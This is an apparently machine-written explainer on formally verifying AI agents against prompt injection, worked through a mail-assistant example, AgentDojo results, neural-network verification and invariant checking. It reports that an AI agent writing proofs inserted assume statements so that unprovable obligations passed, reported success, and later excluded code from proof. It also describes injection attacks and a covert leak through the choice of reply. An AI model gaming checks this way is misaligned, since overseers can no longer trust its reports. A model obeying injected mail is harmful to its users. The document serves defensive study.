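# Formal verification and invariant checking of AI applications: what noninterference and complete attack coverage would require

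## The application, the attacker and the kinds of security claim

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a described system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Invariant checking is a narrower method that looks for a reachable state that breaks an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Engineers developed both for ordinary programs and circuits, whose behaviour people specified line by line. An AI application is harder to describe precisely because part of its behaviour comes from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The term "AI application" covers the model together with the code, tools, policies, data and services it runs with. If the model's output leads to actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, the application is an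 agent.

Someone who reads that an agent is "verified" or "provably secure" needs to know which security claim is meant, because the possible claims differ greatly in strength. To understand how they differ, the reader has to know how an agent comes to act and how an outsider could misdirect it.

### From request to tool call

The running example is a mail assistant with three tools. It can read incoming mail, send replies, and look up the user's account records, which are secret.

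The model takes in text and puts out text. An ordinary program, the harness, does everything else, such as opening a mailbox. If the user types "see what Dana wants and answer her", the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model's output is either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is short, structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the output is a call to the mail-reading tool with Dana as an argument. The harness parses the call, runs the function behind the tool, appends the result (the body of Dana's mail) to the text, and calls the model again. The next output may be a call to the sending tool. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment built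 around this loop, in which some tasks take as many as 18 calls.

Because the harness executes the model's calls, a developer can put a check between parsing a call and executing it. The check works the same way however odd the model's output is.

In this loop the model chooses every call. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses a stricter design in which a trusted planner writes out the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The model only carries out particular steps, such as summarising an email. Dongol's proofs do not extend to agents whose model chooses every call.

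A run is one complete execution, from the request to the last output. It is a sequence of states and the actions that lead from one state to the next. A state includes the text so far, the contents of the mailbox and whatever else the harness tracks. The same request can produce many runs, because the mail or the model's output can vary.

### Prompt injection

Dana's mail ended up in the same text as the user's request, as does every other mail the assistant reads, and anyone can send one. Untrusted content is text that an outsider may have written, such as an incoming mail or a web page. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content and the model follows them. One attack text by Debenedetti and colleagues is written as if it came from the user, with the model's name and a request to do one extra job before the original one. Without breaking into any system, an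 attacker could mail this text to the assistant with "send me the account number" as the extra job. The harness fetches the mail because the user asked for it, the model outputs a call to the sending tool, and the harness carries out the call, which looks like any other.

Developers tell the model to ignore instructions in mail, and some also wrap tool results in special marks to show where outside text begins and ends. But the warning and the marks are part of the same text stream as the mail and tool results. How much they affect the model's behavior depends on its training, and nobody can derive from that training a rule about their effect that always holds.

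Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text in a slot where the database cannot read it as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues also cite 2024 measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found no usable separation between instructions and data in the models of the time, and found that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

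Newer models resist known attacks better. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the test environment for the UK government's evaluation software, reproduces leaderboard figures for a single standard attack text. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and in 7% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. But a developer cannot conclude from this improvement that text from a given source will never act as an instruction, which a guarantee would require.

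### What the attacker can do, and what has to work

An attacker model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can write, see and know. For the mail assistant, the attacker can send any number of mails with any content, sees replies sent to their own addresses but not the user's screen, and knows how the harness works, including its rules. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the account records, the harness or the AI model. Narisetty and colleagues call a similar attacker model standard in the field and add that the attacker is adaptive, meaning they can try again and tailor each attempt to the defence in place.

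These details change results. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4o succeeded 23.7% of the time when its text addressed the model by the wrong name, and 45.8% when it used no name. Dongol describes an agent that passes a security test against an attacker who sees the contents and order of its messages, but fails the same test when the attacker also sees the time of each step.

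The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the mail assistant, it includes the harness, the functions behind the tools, and whatever decides which mail counts as untrusted. Ideally it excludes the model, since the model is the part an attacker can persuade. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy before the proofs apply. One is that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, the component that allows or denies each request. Another is that the attacker cannot write to any source the agent treats as trusted. This assumption is easy to violate, for example by trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. A user can also violate it by pasting a stranger's text into their own request, a case that Narisetty and colleagues raise. The harness then treats the stranger's words as the user's,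 so every later check relies on the wrong label.

### Two rules for the mail assistant

Under the no-send rule, the assistant may not send anything once it has read untrusted mail. The harness sets a flag at the first such read and refuses every later call to the sending tool. Fenced Summariser, one of Dongol's small example agents, has a similar rule. A user asks it to summarise a mail that contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the user's account number in it. By the time the model outputs that call, the monitor has already withdrawn the page-fetching tool. The no-send rule also stops the assistant from answering Dana's mail, though it can still summarise it.

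If the assistant's job is to answer mail, the builders might instead choose the fixed-reply rule, which allows the assistant to reply only to the sender and only with one of eight fixed meeting times. The harness checks the recipient against the sender and the text against the list of times, and refuses any reply that doesn't match both. Builders would choose only one of the two rules, because under both the assistant could never reply to a mail it had read.

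### Four claims

The weakest claim is that a declared invariant holds, meaning that a stated condition is true in every state the application can reach. For the fixed-reply rule, the condition is that the assistant has sent Dana nothing but one of the eight times and has not replied to anyone else. Builders can often prove an invariant from the harness alone, without assuming anything about the model's output, by showing that the condition holds at the start and that no step breaks it.

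The claim that the whole application meets its specification means that every possible run, from request to final answer, does what the specification demands. For example, the specification might require that whenever the user asks the assistant to answer a meeting request, the sender gets a time at which the user is free. An assistant that refuses to send anything obeys both rules but fails this specification. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call likewise passes the security test trivially, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The claim now also covers the model, because the model's output determines which time is sent. Observing the assistant cannot establish that every possible run meets the specification. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes observing an agent as it runs to estimate its probability of success, but concedes that this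 proves nothing about paths the agent has not taken.

Noninterference, which a later section defines formally, requires that changing protected inputs changes nothing a given observer sees. If the assistant runs twice on the same mail, once with £200 in the account and once with £9,000, the sender must receive the same reply both times. Violations show up only when two runs are compared, so an assistant can follow the fixed-reply rule perfectly in every run and still leak information. For example, an attacker could send a mail asking for the third time on the list if the balance is above £1,000 and the fourth if it is not. Either reply is on the list and goes to the right person, but if the assistant complies, the attacker learns whether the balance is above £1,000. For integrity, noninterference requires instead that untrusted inputs change nothing trusted. An assistant that answers mail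 can hardly meet that requirement for its replies, since the mail ought to influence the answer.

The last claim is that every attack has been accounted for, meaning everything that anyone within the attacker model could write or do. For the mail assistant, the claim might be that no series of mails, in any language, gets the account number out, even if the sender has studied the harness's source code. Attack coverage is the share of possible attacks, under a stated attacker model, that a test or proof accounts for. A test covers the mails somebody tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many if its argument does not depend on their contents. Narisetty and colleagues criticize researchers for measuring resistance to a known set of attacks and treating the result as resistance to attackers. A coverage claim also has to include another security claim that defines a successful attack. Success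 could mean breaking an invariant or causing any leak at all, and an assistant under the fixed-reply rule could do well on the first definition and badly on the second.

### AgentDojo

Many of the measurements in later sections come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates four settings in which an agent works with 74 tools: an office workspace (mail, calendar and file storage), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks (such as "How many appointments do I have today?") and attack goals (such as sending a security code from the user's inbox to the attacker). A security case pairs one user task with one attack goal from the same setting, and the first release included every such pair.

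| Setting | User tasks | Attack goals, 2024 | Security cases, 2024 | Security cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models against injections, gives the later counts, which are for version 1.2.1. All of the growth is in Workspace, which went from 6 attack goals to 14. Some of the new goals involve mass data theft and came from *agentdojo inspect*, a fork of the code that also fixed faulty tasks. Percentages from 2024 and 2026 may therefore have different denominators.

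In each test case, AgentDojo puts the attack text into data that the agent should come across while doing the user's task. Ordinary code then runs two checks. The utility check tests whether the agent completed the user's task, based on its answer and the state of the simulated setting before and after. The security check tests whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The checks yield three rates: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker reaches the goal, known as the attack success rate.

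An attack on AgentDojo counts only if it succeeds completely. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on this benchmark, specifies that the agent must reach the goal with the required arguments. One travel goal in the original release asked for both a booking at the most expensive hotel in Paris and an email with the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded attack success rate was 0%. Papers differ in how many tries they allow. *Render Before Reading* uses seven attack texts per pair and counts the pair as broken if any of them works, which gives a higher success rate than a single text would.

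The utility check also has flaws. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found cases where the attack text overwrote information the task needed, such as the amounts on a bill the agent had to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. They also found checks that were too strict, including a Slack task that required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox and so failed an agent that sent the right summary plus something else. Correcting these faults raised undefended GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from about 61% to 72%.

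In other cases, an agent can satisfy both checks by doing the user's task and the attacker's. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) counted 186 such runs among 2,592 with an attack present, using four small models on 36 of AgentDojo's tasks. The attack text reached the model in only 1,089 of the 2,592 runs. In the others, the agent never opened the poisoned item, so its failure to obey is no evidence of resistance. The proportion reached may well be higher for a current frontier model, because small models stray from the task more often than large ones. Still, a low attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how often the attack reached the model.

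AgentDojo also confines each attack to a single task, as *Bad Memory* (2026) points out. None of the 949 cases includes an email that gets the assistant to save an instruction in its long-term memory for use the following week.

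## What it would take to verify an entire AI application

To prove that every possible run of the mail assistant meets its specification, builders would have to reason about everything that affects what it sends. That means the specification itself, the model, the harness, the policies and configuration, the tools and the outside services behind them, the operating system and hardware, and any person who approves actions. A proof about one layer usually depends on assumptions about another. For example, a proof about the harness assumes that the sending tool delivers a mail only to the address it is given. If the tool also copies the mail to someone else, the assistant leaks information even though the proof is correct.

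Engineers have proved substantial things about some of these layers. For others, nobody has a formal statement to prove.

### The written specification

To prove that an application meets a requirement, builders must first state it in a formal language. The fixed-reply rule is easy to formalize because it requires only that the recipient be the sender and the text be one of eight strings. The fuller requirement, that anyone asking for a meeting gets a time when the user is free, is harder. Builders have to define what counts as a meeting request, decide which calendar entries count as busy, and settle what the assistant does when the user writes "Thursday's fine unless the school rings". Each request also adds its own goal, so part of the specification arrives in ordinary language while the assistant is running, and something has to translate it into the formal language.

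Such translators exist for narrow domains. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into temporal logic for a planner with formal guarantees. The paper also cites a 2025 case study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether the models captured the intended meaning.

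Human experts also write specifications that don't match what they intended. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects that use bounded model checking. In this method, a program searches all executions of a piece of code, up to a set length, for a violation. They found specification errors in 35 checks across ten projects, and at least 21 of the faulty checks still passed. One of them, in the encryption library s2n-tls, was meant to confirm that two bytes combine into the right number. Because C evaluates an equality before an "or", the check passed whenever the upper byte was not zero, even if the combined number was wrong. Another check began with an assumption that no input could satisfy, so the proof covered no inputs.

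### The model

To verify a neural network f, researchers try to prove that its output f(x) meets a given condition for every input x in a region X. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and the condition might be that "stop sign" gets the highest score. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

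A network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear function in between. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many verifiers work out the range of values each part of the network can take when the input stays in X. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that the output is at most 2. To prove that the output is at most 1.5, the verifier splits the range of x at zero. On each half, one term is always zero, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim. But with n ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative, the verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases.

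Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously difficult puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark based on one of these puzzles, 3-SAT. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula made of three-term clauses. Each network input represents one variable. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input brings the first output to at least 1 and keeps the second at or below 0, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists has also solved the puzzle. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and four of the thirteen competing tools settled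 all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables.

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Each case pairs one region with one condition.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
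| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2, a language model Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Size is also not the only difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 case but left 77 cases unresolved for the far smaller vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models. The two vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers because the benchmark's designers shrank them to make them easier to verify, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

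Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with findable counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

Koohestani considers exhaustive verification infeasible at the scale of modern language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes current methods as limited to small networks, but suggests, based on recent progress, that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

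Even with faster verifiers, builders would still lack a formal condition to verify. For the mail assistant, X should contain every mail with hidden instructions, and the output should never obey them, but nobody has formally defined "hidden instructions" or "obey". Dana's mail ought to influence the reply, so the condition can't require the output to stay the same whatever an outsider writes. A rule that the model may use facts in a mail but must ignore requests is also hard to apply. "I've changed address, so please answer me at this one" contains both, and whether the assistant should comply depends on who wrote it and what the user would want. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have not yet developed an adequate mathematical model of the space of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and of changes in meaning.

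The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers work around this gap. One of the two is trained to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each such question, used a separate language model to convert every rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checked the classifier on every point in the box. Such a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it does not verify the conversion into numbers. Although the designers had trained the classifiers to handle these boxes, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of cases. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

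*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating types of transformer to automata, abstract machines that mathematicians understand well. This could establish what each type can and cannot compute. Builders would still have to define which sentences in an email count as instructions the model should not follow.

### Rice's theorem and finite contexts

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. For any such property that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. "Never sends mail to a stranger" is such a property, so nobody can build a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every possible agent. People who conclude from the theory of computation that verifying an AI application is impossible in principle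 usually have this theorem in mind.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving the property for a particular agent. For example, if a harness contains no code for sending anything, its builders can prove in one line that it never sends mail to a stranger. Verification tools also get around the theorem by sometimes returning "unknown" or by accepting only programs in a restricted language.

A language model is also more limited than the programs in Rice's theorem, which can use unlimited memory. It reads at most a fixed number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs, which could in principle all be tested. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible emails of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A context of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Testing them all is infeasible, although a method that reasons about whole regions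 of inputs at once would not need to. An application can also have unlimited memory even though its model is finite, for example if an assistant can store any number of notes.

### The harness, the policies and the falling cost of proof

Formal verification fits the harness best because a proof there can treat the model's output as arbitrary text. To prove the no-send rule, builders show that every read of untrusted mail sets the flag, that nothing clears it, and that the harness calls the sending tool only when the flag is unset. They can also check a formal model of the design before they write the code. A later section describes a verified harness called LLMbda.

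A proof about a design may not carry over to the program that runs. *Containment Verification* (2026) develops proofs about an agent's actions without assuming the model behaves well, but they apply to a mathematical state machine and don't cover the running Python program, concurrency, timing or hardware. The paper also reports a failure in which the verifier accepted the specification while nothing monitored the safety conditions at run time. It recommends also checking that each safety condition applies to at least one state the system can reach.

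Until recently, proving properties of the code itself took more work than most builders could take on. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports an attempt to have AI agents do this work. The agents, which used first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote nearly all of about 78,000 lines of security software in Ada and SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. They wrote each routine together with a contract, a formal statement of what the routine requires and delivers. The tool GNATprove turned the code and contracts into proof obligations, mathematical statements that must all hold if the code meets its contracts, and passed them to automatic solvers. When a solver failed, the agent read the error and revised its work. A human supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proof steps.

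GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations, about a tenth of them for a component that a human had written. Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, which took a junior developer about six weeks, or 240 working hours. Supervising the agent took roughly six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Philipp gets 20 by also counting review and the preparation of the agent's instructions. The factor is a rough guide at best because it is based on a comparison with only one developer.

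Most of the proofs also establish less than full correctness. They show that some of the simpler parts, such as hash functions and the AES cipher, compute the right result. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. None of the protocols has a proof of security.

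The proofs missed several faults. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof obligation passed because no contract specified the order of the fields. The mistake surfaced when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In an early project, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted statements telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp instructed it not to do this, the agent began excluding code from proof. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates over the network, so Philipp relies on human review to catch the others.

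With a loop of this kind, the mail assistant's builders could verify the harness, the policy-checking code, and any tools they write themselves with little effort, though they might first have to rewrite that code in a language with good proof tools. The loop would not help with the model, because no one has a specification for it, or with services that other companies run.

Policies and configuration need their own proof because they determine which rules the harness enforces. Suppose the builders prove that the no-send rule holds for an assistant with three tools, and an administrator later adds a calendar tool that emails invitations. The flag still blocks the sending tool, but the assistant can now send mail through the calendar tool. To rule this out, builders must either prove the rule for every configuration they permit or repeat the proof after each change.

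The verification tool's settings also affect what gets checked, so two projects can both report successful verification after checking quite different things. Kolyakov and colleagues found that projects using CBMC, a tool for C, had enabled 97% of the default checks and 53% of the optional ones. Projects using Kani, a similar tool for Rust, had enabled all of the default checks and none of the optional ones.

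### Tools, outside services and hardware

A simple proof could easily miss how email handles replies. A message can name one address as its sender and a different one for replies. If the harness compares the recipient with the sender's address but the mail service uses the reply address, an attacker can write to the assistant in Dana's name and receive the answer. The harness's proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a wrong assumption about the mail service. Builders can write a contract for each outside service, but they usually can't inspect the service's code, and its operator may change it without telling them.

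Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, showed how much such assumptions matter. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose developers had proved the central protocols correct. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the failures were in the parts assumed to be correct. Verifying an AI application would require many more such assumptions, since its model and most of its services have no proof at all.

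The application depends on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Philipp's proofs concern source code, and the compiler that turned it into machine code has not been proved correct. Some operating-system components have been, notably the seL4 kernel, though its proof assumes that the hardware works. Builders could run the harness on a verified kernel, but the model would probably still run on a cloud provider's processors, with unverified software.

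Proofs about the model also depend on the software and processors that run it. Many neural network verifiers assume exact real numbers, whereas processors round their results. According to Ladner and colleagues, an input very close to the boundary of a condition can count as a counterexample on one setup and not on another. For the competition, they fixed one version of the software to make the results reproducible. A company deploying a model would have to show that the rounding errors of its own software and processors stay within the limits the proof allows.

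### People who approve actions

As a last safeguard, many builders have the assistant show each reply to a person and wait for approval. They can prove that no mail leaves without a click and that the screen shows the same text and recipient the harness will use, but not that the person will read the screen and decide correctly. If the proof for the whole application depends on that, the person becomes part of the trusted base, and the proof relies on an assumption known to be sometimes false.

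Even a careful person can lack the information to decide. In the attack on the fixed-reply rule from the previous section, the assistant's choice of meeting time leaks information about the account balance to the attacker. The user sees a polite reply to Dana with a reasonable time in it and approves, because nothing on the screen shows that the time depended on the balance.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

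A proof that covered every layer so far would establish what the assistant sends, but the effects of an email depend on the world outside the application. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees about those effects as well. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof covering all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

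Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach because tests can't show that no dangerous inputs exist. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release. Test results also carry over only if later inputs resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely when an attacker chooses them. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

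Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification or world model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols and hold in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He argued that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model that precisely, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. *When the World Is the Test Suite* similarly argues that a robot's program can be verified against a correct specification and still act unsafely if the sensors report the wrong state or an action has an effect the model did not predict.

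Dalrymple and colleagues have partial answers. Developers can use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, so that one bad definition matters less. They can also make the world model cautious, allowing for more outcomes than will really occur, much as a bridge engineer designs for a heavier load than any expected. But the model still has to include every relevant effect, and too much caution would forbid useful actions. For example, an assistant with a sufficiently cautious model could never reply to Dana if any reply might upset her.

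Later researchers have tried to learn the model from experience. Koohestani estimates an agent's chance of success as it runs. Developers define the states and actions, the software counts how often each action leads from one state to another, and a model checker computes the probability from those frequencies. Koohestani works this way because a proof made before deployment may not hold in the real world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and should detect and correct departures from the specification as they run. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error.

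These proposals address the objection that people can't write a whole world model by hand. They help less with security because they reintroduce the weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues found in testing. Frequencies and errors measured on past mail describe future mail only if the two are alike, and an attacker can send something the assistant has never seen. Guarantees of this kind look most achievable where the relevant world is small and digital. For example, builders need a model of the mail system to prove that the assistant sends nothing except one of eight strings to one address, but they would need a model of the people who read its replies to prove that those replies never harm anyone.

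## Writing invariants and checking them before deployment

Builders check an invariant against a description of the harness, so they can do it before the assistant handles any real mail. They choose the harm to prevent, name the variables that describe the application's state, write the rule as a condition on those variables, and replace the language model with an arbitrary choice of action. Then they either prove that the condition always holds or have a program search for a state that breaks it. The no-send rule is small enough to work through by hand.

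### The no-send rule in three bits

The harm is that a stranger's mail gets the assistant to send something. A condition on a single state can't refer to the past, so one variable has to record whether the assistant has read untrusted mail. Three bits are enough:

- u is 1 if the assistant has read untrusted mail.
- h is 1 if it holds the sending tool.
- p is 1 if a message is waiting to go out.

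The rule is "u = 1 implies p = 0". The assistant starts at (u, h, p) = (0, 1, 0) and can take two steps.

| Step | Requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read untrusted mail | nothing | u = 1, h = 0, p = 0 |
| Queue a message | h = 1 | p = 1 |

Here the harness enforces the rule by removing the sending tool at the first read. The read also cancels any waiting message, since one queued just before the read would otherwise break the rule. The example leaves out message delivery because it sets p back to 0, which can't break the rule.

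In this description, builders replace the language model with an arbitrary choice among the steps whose requirements hold in the current state. Whatever text the real model puts out, the harness either carries out one of these steps or does nothing, so every run of the real assistant is also a run of the description. If the rule holds in every run of the description, it holds for any model. But the list of steps has to be complete. If the assistant could also run commands on the user's computer, it could send mail that way, and the description would need a step for that.

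Because the description lets the assistant choose its actions arbitrarily, it includes some runs that would hardly ever occur in practice, such as one where the assistant queues a message before the user has asked for anything. A search may therefore report a violation that no real model would cause. Builders also can't use this method to show that the assistant gets its work done, because the description allows it to do nothing forever.

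With three bits, a search takes a minute on paper. From the start, queuing leads to (0, 1, 1) and reading leads to (1, 0, 0). From (0, 1, 1), reading also leads to (1, 0, 0). From (1, 0, 0), reading again changes nothing and queuing is impossible because h = 0. The assistant can therefore reach only three of the eight combinations. None of them has both u = 1 and p = 1, so the rule holds.

Larger systems have too many states to list, so builders may use induction instead. They show that the rule holds at the start and that no step leads from a state that satisfies it to one that breaks it. This proof fails for the no-send rule, even though the rule is true. The state (1, 1, 0) satisfies "u = 1 implies p = 0", but because h = 1, the assistant could queue a message there and reach (1, 1, 1), which breaks the rule. The assistant never reaches (1, 1, 0), but the rule doesn't exclude that state.

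We can fix this by proving a second condition, "u = 1 implies h = 0", together with the rule. Both hold at the start, because u = 0. Both hold after a read, because it sets h and p to 0. Queuing requires h = 1, so by the second condition u must be 0 beforehand. Queuing doesn't change u, so both conditions still hold afterwards. A condition that can be proved this way is called an inductive invariant. The design works because an assistant that has read untrusted mail no longer has the tool, which is what the second condition states.

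Finding the extra condition is often the hard part. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 24 open-source projects and found loop invariants, the equivalent conditions for loops in code, in only three. They suggest this may be because loop invariants are difficult to write.

Suppose users complain that the assistant can't answer anyone, and the builders add a step that grants the sending tool again, with no requirement and the effect h = 1. The proof fails because the new step leads from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which violates the second condition. A search finds a complete counterexample: read, grant, queue. The builders could allow the grant only while u = 0, but the assistant loses the tool only by reading, which sets u = 1, so the grant could never restore it. (A later section covers a theorem about when an agent must give up its tools.) They could instead reset all three bits when a new conversation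 starts. The proof then succeeds, but u = 0 no longer means what it did if text from the old mail survives in the assistant's long-term memory.

The fixed-reply rule needs different variables, including a list of the messages sent so far. The condition is that every message on the list went to the person it answers and contains one of the eight times. Builders have to store each message with the address it answers. If they stored only the address the assistant is answering now, the condition would fail as soon as the assistant moved on from Dana to someone else, because the message to Dana would no longer match. With the right variables, induction proves the condition directly, since the only step that adds a message to the list requires that message to meet the condition.

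### Model checkers and solvers

A model checker automates the search. It starts from the initial state, finds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in one more, and continues until it finds a violation or no new states turn up. Because it covers shorter runs first, the first violation it finds is the shortest. Many engineers write the description in TLA+, a language for states and steps, and search it with a program called TLC.

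Each extra bit can double the number of states, and the text of an email can take more values than any program could list. Engineers therefore search a small version of the system, for example one with two senders and three emails. According to the course page *Specifying Systems in TLA+*, exhaustive checking of a bounded state space gives high confidence but does not ensure "the total absence of bugs".

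A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can check a rule without listing states. Builders give it a formula whose unknowns can be bits, numbers, text or lists. The solver finds values that make the formula true, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer. To check an induction step, builders ask for a state that satisfies the rule and a step from that state to one that breaks the rule. For the no-send rule on its own, the solver would return the state (1, 1, 0) and the queuing step. With the second condition added, it would report that no such values exist, which completes the proof. A solver can settle questions about all whole numbers because it works on the formula instead of trying the numbers one by one.

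Bounded model checking, the method behind the code checks that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, also uses a solver. The checker combines a formula describing all executions up to a set length with the negation of the property, so any solution is an execution that breaks the property.

### Google's verifier for CEL policies

Many organisations write access rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. These rules can decide, for example, whether Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, accepts a new program. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a CEL verifier, based on the solver Z3, for teams whose AI agents write and rewrite these rules. Google is concerned that an agent may fit a rule to the existing tests, which try only some of the possible inputs, so that the rule passes every test but fails in production.

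Google's main example is a policy about which programs may run. The first matching line decides:

1. If the program is privileged and would run in production, allow it.
2. If the requester is an administrator or has approval, allow it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

Whoever writes the policy also writes an invariant, which assumes that the requester has no approval and is not an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses the request. The verifier then looks for an input that satisfies the assumptions but is allowed. It finds a request to deploy a privileged program to production, made without approval by someone who belongs to no groups. Line 1 allows this request before line 2 can check for approval. Deleting line 1 fixes the policy, because the rest allows only administrators and approved requests.

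The verifier can also check whether a condition holds for every input, and whether two versions of a rule always agree. In one of Google's examples, a guardrail is supposed to cover all network ports with the condition "above 1024 or at most 80", and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. In another, an AI agent shortens a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, but omits a pair of parentheses. CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the new version also allows port 443 outside production.

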